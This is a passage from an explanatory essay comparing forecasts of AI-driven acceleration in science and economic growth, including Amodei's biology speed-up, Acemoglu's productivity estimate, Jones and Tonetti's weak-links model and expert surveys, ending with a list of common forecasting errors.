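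The rest of biology would have to speed up too. If major discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times faster, and ten years bring 55 years of progress instead of 100. Amodei argues that everything else mostly follows from these discoveries, but that later work also takes experiments and trials.

He supports the tenfold guess by noting that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also seem to have come later than they could have. Scientists first saw CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for gene editing.

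Better thinking would not have removed all of that delay. An important clue came in 2005, when researchers matched DNA from CRISPR regions to viral DNA. Few viral sequences were available for comparison in the 1980s, so some of the 25 years belongs in *D*, the time for gathering data. Repeated success can also reflect better funding and equipment, and a list of famous discoveries leaves out similar projects that failed.

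Amodei doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5–10. Both would require a speed-up of roughly a hundredfold or more, but ten years leave time for 40 successive three-month experiments, compared with only four in one year. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated a tenfold speed-up for an imaginary project, but their figure depended on the assumption that three months of laboratory work could not be shortened.

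Clinical trials are less of an obstacle to Amodei's forecast than they first appear. He points out that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need large groups to detect any benefit. As a rule, a trial of a drug with three times the effect needs about one-ninth as many patients. Regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months. If trials of a good drug took about a year and researchers needed only a few attempts, they could finish within the decade. This reasoning doesn't apply to a drug against ageing unless researchers find an early measurement that reliably predicts a longer life.

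### Acemoglu's half a percent

Acemoglu adds up the tasks AI could improve. According to MIT Sloan, he starts from research suggesting that AI could replace or assist with almost 20% of tasks in the American labour market, and judges that only about a quarter of these would be profitable. In Fortune (2024), he gives the resulting share as 4.6% and the average productivity gain on those tasks as about 14%:

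0.046 × 0.14 ≈ 0.0064

That is 0.64% over ten years, or 0.66% using his unrounded figures. He lowers this to about 0.55% because many of the remaining tasks are harder for AI to learn. Acemoglu still used 0.55% in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and used different inputs. They reached a much larger estimate, that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over the decade. The share of profitable tasks could also grow as AI becomes cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 500-fold in less than three years. But businesses also have to pay to integrate AI, and that cost may fall more slowly.

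Acemoglu leaves science out of his estimate, which matters more for scientific problems. His reason, quoted by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) in *AI in Science*, is that large advances from AI in the scientific process "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". In Fortune, he acknowledges that AI could transform science and make his estimate far too low. His estimate is therefore not evidence about how long an AI would take to solve a problem in biology or physics.

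Acemoglu and Amodei disagree mainly about when very capable AI will arrive. In Partridge's interview *No need to run from the robots*, Acemoglu said he would probably have to rewrite his estimates if a company built general intelligence, but he didn't expect that in the next five to ten years. Hemmadi reports in *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (2026) that in April Acemoglu again rejected predictions by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman of widespread automation within a few years.

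### Weak links

Another sceptical argument extends Amdahl's law to a whole economy. The slowest essential tasks, which economists call weak links, limit total output even if AI excels at many others. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much weak links would hold back the American economy.

Suppose AI could do an unlimited amount of the work that now accounts for a share *s* of GDP. If nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

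(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows the increase in GDP for software, at 2% of GDP, and for all work that people could do remotely on a computer, at about a third.

| σ | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 and report an 18% gain from cognitive work. Agrawal and colleagues note that another 2026 paper by Jones reports a 50% gain, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

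They also simulate how automation might spread. If machines keep improving relative to people at the historical rate for American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

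These results depend on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry had been automated over the decades, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, their minimum figure for how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6% a year to 0.1%. They also describe the paper as preliminary.

Critics mostly question how soon the weak links will disappear. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how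 seriously economists take such bottlenecks.

Science has its own weak links. For example, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers calculate very quickly, but people still decide which hypothesis to test. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last weak link will be human checking. The backlog of unchecked proofs among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts fits this argument, although Lean had already reduced the need for human checking.

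A forecaster can't assume that an economy-wide limit applies to a single project. Jones and Tonetti mention running a kindergarten class as a task that people may keep doing for decades, but building a quantum computer doesn't require automating that task. For that project, the likely weak link is making each chip, which takes 16 of the 20 weeks in the AI-assisted cycle estimated earlier.

### Harder ideas and more papers

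Ideas also seem to be getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology progressed at a roughly constant rate. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for λ and β, each time technology doubles, keeping up the same rate of progress takes about nine times as many researchers.

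The diminishing returns from adding researchers are a strong reason to reject forecasts that assume twice as many researchers will always bring twice as much progress. But the model by MacAskill and Moorhouse already includes this loss, so critics should not subtract it again. They also mention evidence that about half of the apparent loss comes from the newcomers being less able on average. Copies of an AI would all be equally able, although they would still duplicate one another's work.

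The average also hides sudden changes in particular fields. In 2016, a forecaster who expected the long standstill in protein structure prediction to continue would have failed to predict AlphaFold 2.

In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "production-progress paradox" in which the number of scientific papers has grown exponentially but breakthroughs have not kept pace. They think AI could widen this gap by making papers easier to produce without making good ideas easier to find. AI could also lead researchers to make mistakes with methods they don't understand. Their own review found errors in more than 600 papers that used machine learning.

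A large study gives them some support. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Hao and colleagues, who analysed 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrank by about 5% with the adoption of AI. Productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the comparison can't show that AI caused the whole difference in output. Persuasion's *The real reason science is broken* cites a study of college admissions essays as part of its evidence that AI makes writing more alike, but such essays are only a loose guide to research.

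Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence mostly concerns people using today's tools, while Amodei's forecast concerns an AI that does the research itself. In *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a forum post about their essay, a reader calls its framing misleading. The effect Bloom measured may also explain some of the paradox, since a field will publish more papers per breakthrough if breakthroughs get harder. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning is still useful for choosing an endpoint, because the number of papers can rise even if nobody solves the problem. A blind test like CASP would reveal the lack of progress.

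### What surveys and platforms ask

Few surveys cover when AI will achieve a particular scientific result. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 339 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof survives review, AI will have done so within about a year of the survey.

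In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question presented the argument that a feedback loop, in which AI does nearly all research, could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Most of those who answered thought the argument had at least an even chance of being right. Their expertise was in AI, rather than in how long experiments take in biology or physics.

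Forecasters on Metaculus predict when the first general AI system will be announced. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the median forecast was mid-2030 in February 2025, and by 26 July 2026 it had moved to October 2032. The system must pass robotics tests as well as a long conversation test, so it might qualify years after an AI had become an excellent theorist. The median is therefore not a direct estimate of when the periods of faster science forecast by Amodei and by MacAskill and Moorhouse would start.

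The publisher Wiley surveyed about 2,400 researchers in 2025, and 84% said they used AI, up from 57% a year earlier. The figure includes people who use AI to polish an email as well as people who use it to design an experiment. It doesn't measure how much sooner AI helps them finish a project.

### The forecasts compared

None of these forecasts estimates the computation that a named scientific problem would take. The table sets out their other assumptions.

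| Forecast | Prediction | AI assumed | Experiments | Improvement in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of average technological progress in ten years | Matches all human researchers at the start | Tenfold allowance | Research effort grows 5- to 25-fold a year |
| Amodei | 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 years | Millions of copies, each above Nobel level | Keep the speed-up near tenfold | Not needed after the start |
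| Acemoglu | About 0.55% more productivity in ten years | Assists with or replaces 4.6% of tasks | Science left out | Too little to change the estimate |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | Incomes 13% above trend in 2060 | Automation spreads as in the past | Slowest tasks limit output | Machines gain on people by 3.6% a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | Growth near 10% a year in 2040 | Automation spreads much faster | Slowest tasks limit output | Machines gain on people by 9.5% a year |
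| Narayanan and Kapoor | No figure; science may slow down | Today's tools, used by people | Errors and poor incentives persist | Not the main issue |

### Common errors

- **Quoting task speed as project speed.** Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or weeks. Ten years is about what the whole process takes, including trials in patients. Weeks might be realistic for the design alone. A forecaster should list the steps and apply a separate speed-up to each.
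- **Ignoring failed attempts.** Failed attempts made up most of the cost of each solution in Epoch AI's test on Erdős problems. Lists of past breakthroughs leave out the failures too. A better forecast starts from all the projects that looked promising at the time and asks how many succeeded.
- **Generalising from AlphaFold.** Blekhman quotes Hassabis describing AlphaFold as a billion years of PhD time done in one. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate 300 billion hours of research, or about 150 million working years. Both figures credit AlphaFold with the laboratory work it would take to determine every structure it predicted, though nobody planned to do most of that work. They also leave out the decades of experiments behind its training data, and other fields, such as RNA structure prediction, lack an archive of that size.
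- **Treating current bottlenecks as permanent.** Acemoglu's 4.6% depends on what AI can do and what it costs, and both are changing quickly. Laboratories also removed much of the delay in DNA sequencing once they had better machines. But a forecaster who expects a bottleneck to disappear should say what will replace the slow step, and include the time needed to build and test the replacement.
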